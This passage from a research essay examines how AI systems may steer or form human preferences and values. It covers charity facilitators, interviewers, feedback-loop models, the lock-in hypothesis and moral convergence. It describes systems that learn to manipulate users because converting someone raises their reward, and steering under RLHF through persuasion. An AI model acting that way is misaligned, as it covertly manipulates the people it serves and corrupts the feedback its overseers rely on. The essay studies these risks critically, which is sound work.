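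A more recent experiment shows that people can approve of a process that steers them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide real donations among charities before and after a five-minute discussion. AI facilitators shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points without significantly improving agreement. People still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they found it more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator had steered the result. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis of individual charities, so the exact shifts are less certain than the preference.

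Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism to make its drafts represent a range of views. They suggest showing people how the model expects them to vote, so that they can correct it. They also suggest that an AI could coach people in expressing their views before the group discussion, but warn that this could lead to manipulation. Coaching would also remove the best record of what people thought before the AI became involved, unless they wrote their views down first. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which saves people time but gives them fewer chances to object.

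### Finding a preference or forming one

People often need help to say what they want. One of Li's participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A good interviewer would have asked about other endings and got a more accurate rule. *DimSteer* suggests that writers may not know they want a message to be warmer or more direct until they see the option. A blank page also shapes the answer, because it favours people who write easily and whatever happens to be on their minds.

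The resident might tell an AI interviewer that she wants less noise. The AI then asks whether she misses knowing her neighbours, and she says yes, that is what has bothered her since she moved in. The question may have uncovered an old wish, or it may have given her a new one and made ordinary memories look like evidence for it. She would feel that she had recognised something about herself in either case, so her agreement can't show which happened.

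Forming a new preference during an interview isn't necessarily bad, since people also do it when they talk to friends. It becomes a problem when the council treats that preference as something residents wanted before anyone asked. If a resident already had the preference, a different interviewer should usually be able to find it too, and the resident should still hold it a week later.

### Safeguards that can be measured

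The simplest safeguard is to get people's answers in their own words before they see a draft or a suggested consideration. "I don't know" has to be an acceptable answer, or people will make up a view. The Habermas Machine experiments and the charity experiment both recorded people's positions first. Researchers can then compare those positions with the final answers, though they also need a control group that answers twice without AI.

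Randomising which way the model leans, as a developer could do with a rating assistant, also works for interviewers. Suppose the council interviews 600 residents, a random half with a model that tends to raise the benefits of the closure and the rest with one that tends to raise the costs. If 62 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other end up in favour, the choice of interviewer shifted support by 12 points, give or take about 8. The council should report both groups' figures. Using several commercial models may not vary the lean enough, because IssueBench found that they mostly lean the same way.

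The same method works for drafts. Suppose 70 percent of residents approve a statement that leans towards the closure, and 65 percent of a similar group approve one that leans against it. At least 35 percent of residents would then approve whichever statement they saw, so their approval is weak evidence of what they want.

A retest after a delay shows how much of the answer lasts. If support rises from 50 to 60 percent during the interviews and is 53 percent a week later, while people without an interview stay at 50, most of the increase was temporary. The interviewer could still have formed a preference that lasts. The retest should be done without the AI. Because the resident could easily repeat a statement she remembers approving, it should also include new questions, such as whether she would give up her own parking space for the closure.

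## Are the values that AI is aligned to being changed by AI?

A council can ask residents the same questions a week after an AI interview to see whether their answers have moved back. An AI company can't easily do this with the values it wants its models to follow, because many of the people it asks have been using its models for months. Researchers use the term "alignment target" for the wishes, preferences or values that a system should follow. If a system can change its own target, the two may match closely because the developers taught the model what people value, or because people's values have shifted towards those the model expresses.

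### A toy model

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people's average support for closing shopping streets to cars is 40 on a 100-point scale, while a model's answers correspond to 60. In each round, people use the model and move 5 percent of the way towards its position. The developer then retrains the model on people's new views, which moves its answers part of the remaining way towards those views.

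In the first round, people move from 40 to 41. If retraining closes half of the remaining 19 points, the model drops to 50.5, and people's next move is only about half a point. People and the model soon meet near 42. If retraining closes only 5 percent of the remaining gap, the model drops only to 59.05, so it pulls people for much longer and they meet near 50.

| Share of the gap that retraining closes | People end at | Model ends at | Final mismatch |
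|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.9 | 41.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 50.3 | 50.3 | 0 |
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A developer who looked only at the final mismatch would think all three cases had gone equally well, although in the last one the model learned nothing from anyone.

If people move a share *a* of the gap each round and the model then moves a share *s* of what is left, people end up covering *a* / (*a* + *s* − *as*) of the original gap. When both shares are small, the result depends mainly on their relative size. If people moved only 0.5 percent of the gap per round and the model 5 percent, they would again meet near 42. The small effect in the eight-week field experiment is only partly reassuring, because a weak pull can still move people a long way if the model hardly moves.

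The toy model also assumes that nothing else influences people. Suppose that in each round they also moved 5 percent of the way back to 40 because of what they saw on their own streets. As long as the AI kept learning from them, both would eventually return to 40, and the AI's effect would have been temporary. Experience may well correct people in this way about whether shops lose trade, but it is less obvious what would correct them about whether quiet matters more than convenience.

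### Which preferences should count?

In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible under a fixed rule for assigning it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets that rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action can then be good by the person's old preferences and bad by their new ones, so someone has to decide which preferences to judge it by.

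In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Showing him this material scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones.

Suppose the system scores each action by Bob's preferences at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system learns that converting him raises its score. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have an objective close to this one. Scoring every action by his final preferences is worse, because the converted Bob approves even of the first step. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF resembles this second method, because people judge an answer after reading it and the model can score well by persuading them.

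Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects the original Bob. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would try to win him back if he began to doubt them. Serving initial preferences can also lead to a change the person later regrets. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

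They consider five other objectives, and each has its own problem. The system could follow the preferences Bob would have developed without it, but then it wouldn't help him improve on them. It could plan only one step ahead, but clickbait works within one step. It could follow some ideal set of preferences, but somebody would have to choose them. It could maximise current satisfaction provided that Bob's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it, but that often leaves it nothing to do. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

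The numbers alone don't determine which version of Bob is right. The same numbers could apply to someone who dreads exercise, starts anyway and comes to love it, and many people would then side with the later self. Examples like these prove that an objective can go wrong, but they don't prove that any deployed system has learned to change its users' values.

### A loop in the laboratory

Researchers have measured parts of such a loop for simple judgements. The biased AI that changed people's answers about happy and sad faces had learned its bias from other people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 50 people judge sets of 12 faces after a half-second look. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers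 classified 65 percent of new sets as sad.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct labels, it was 96 percent accurate and had almost no bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53 percent of which said "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If the labels are unrelated to the faces, the best guess is always the more common label.

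New participants then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before they saw the network's. They answered "sad" about 50 percent of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61 percent of the time by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't shift like this. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, the figure reached only 55 percent, so the AI label seems to have added to the network's influence.

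In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates about as much as a biased one distorted them, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one had.

Glickman and Sharot's face experiment tracked a bias as it passed from people to an AI and then to other people. They didn't retrain the network on the answers that had drifted, so the "snowball effect" they describe is an extrapolation. They knew the drift was a mistake because the question about the faces had a correct answer, but nobody can score a drift in values that way.

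### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the loop kept going, a population could lock in a false belief, meaning that the belief becomes dominant and further evidence hardly weakens it.

In one mathematical model, people gather noisy evidence about some quantity and also consult an AI, which bases its estimate on theirs. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their new estimates, which makes people more confident still when they consult it again.

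Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. With *n* people, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer if

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, both weights need only be above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth.

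This result is proven for the model, but people may not behave as the model assumes. In its basic version, people never talk to one another, and they trust the AI just as much however often it contradicts their own evidence. The AI also gets all its information from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people could work against lock-in.

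They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulations are better evidence of how lock-in could happen than of whether people would behave this way.

For evidence from people, the researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from a site that offered access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over a year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as expected under the hypothesis if newer versions have learned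 from users.

The result was less clear among the most active 1 percent of users, whom the study followed to check that the change didn't just come from different people using the site. All six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two did so clearly, and the main measure wasn't one of them.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. What people ask a chatbot about is also a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who asks about religion in March and only about tax in June may have the same religious beliefs in both months. A new version might attract different requests because it is better at certain tasks. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compares WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, warns that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average user, though it doesn't test the lock-in hypothesis. Lock-in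 through chatbots has a plausible mechanism but is still a conjecture.

### Are moral views converging?

There is better evidence for one step of the loop, in which a model passes on some of its moral outlook to people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot. One group's chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other's from overall consequences. The researchers used people's verdicts to score how strongly they rejected causing harm and how much they cared about the best outcome. Right afterward, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the first score and 0.98 on the second, with each group leaning toward its own chatbot's approach. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

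These effects are several times larger than those of inline suggestions. But the later test reused the 20 dilemmas people had discussed with the chatbot, so they may have remembered their verdicts without judging new cases any differently. A second experiment with 274 people looked at policies the chatbots hadn't mentioned, such as compulsory vaccination and legalised prostitution. The rule-based chatbot appeared to increase people's attachment to rules and so make them less willing to support new policies, while the consequence-based one had no comparable effect. This conclusion comes from a statistical estimate of how much the change in moral scores carried over to policy opinions, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference in those opinions. In the smaller experiment by Teng and colleagues, the change in moral ratings lasted, but after two weeks there was no overall change in how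 much people wanted to punish the acts.

None of this shows that the public's values are converging, which would require models to shift many people's values in the same direction. They may, since *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight than US adults do to moral concerns typical of liberals, and less to those typical of conservatives. More capable models differed more from the public. The comparison relies on one survey sample, but it suggests that the gap at the start of the toy model is realistic.

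Companies also have a reason to adapt assistants to their users' opinions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) found that 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions and considered those assistants more trustworthy and competent. An assistant that adapts to each user is less likely to move all users toward the same opinions.

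It could instead keep people where they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that learn their users' past values and pull them back towards those values, while the world changes and people try to adapt. For one person facing steady change, the lag behind the world, in time steps, is

(α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user adapts. At the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind. Without the pull, the lag would be 20. The assistant's picture of the user is 1/λ, or 10 steps, out of date in both cases. As in the toy model, the mismatch between person and AI reveals nothing about how far the AI has affected the person.

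The paper contains no data on people, and it assumes that at any time some set of values suits the world best. As a remedy, it proposes weakening the pull whenever a user's values fall behind, but an assistant could do that only if it knew what the best values were.

A developer could learn more by comparing users with people who don't use the model. In the toy model, non-users would still be at 40 while users were at 42, 50 or 60. In practice, the model would also influence non-users indirectly, because users talk to them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 83 people, participants whose chatbot always opposed them trusted it less, but were more likely to change their original opinion in a later online discussion with other people. The effect may also depend on whom people know. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible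 Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), AI moved opinion more in groups of like-minded people than in mixed ones, perhaps because people in mixed groups were already hearing other views.

### Change that people might welcome

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that tools, media and institutions have always influenced what people want, and that societies often do this on purpose. Schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A system that asks people about their preferences can't be entirely neutral either, since preferences partly form as people express them. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that developers manage how AI changes preferences, so that the changes fit the evidence, don't come from manipulation, and are ones people endorse on reflection.

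I find this convincing as a reply to anyone who thinks all influence is corruption. In the toy model, 40 is the figure to protect only because people started there. If 60 were the wiser view, the case in which people moved all the way to 60 would be the best of the three. An AI that had matched public opinion in a slaveholding society and then held people to it would have done great harm.

If a model helped produce people's agreement with it, a defender of the new values can't cite that agreement as evidence for those values. A school has the same problem if it judges its teaching by whether former pupils approve of it. But pupils eventually leave the school, and outsiders and rival schools can object. If nearly everyone uses similar models, there are fewer outsiders to object.

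### Targets other than current preferences

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant, because people build their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences change with context and over time. Learning a score from people's choices is fine for a narrow job like buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against quality. For wider tasks, Tan and colleagues suggest aiming where possible at informed preferences, the ones a person would have after reflection, and more generally at standards that suit the system's role. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards, which would differ between systems.

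The standard for a writing assistant might be that it states the main objection to any argument it supplies. The resident might prefer an assistant that never mentions the traffic on the next street, and rate it more highly. It would still be a bad assistant by that standard, and changing her preferences wouldn't make it a better one.

AI can influence people's informed preferences more easily than their rights. Someone who reflects with the help of a slanted assistant may weigh a slanted set of considerations, which is also the problem with treating their endorsement of a conclusion as proof that it is their own. But if people have a right not to be secretly steered, an assistant that secretly steers them violates that right even if they are content afterwards.

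Norms and rights have the opposite weakness, because they can preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote them. In one extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues found that when a developer set values centrally, distinct communities became more alike, even when they had little contact. So people have to be able to revise the standards, and many of those who revise them will have discussed them with an AI. Tan and colleagues offer their proposals as a research programme, and no one has yet tested whether agreed standards would change less under AI influence than preferences do.

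Timing could help a little. Before the next street comes up for closure, the council could require any assistant it offers residents to make the best case for both sides. Residents would then be agreeing to the rule before they or the assistant had a position that the rule could favour.
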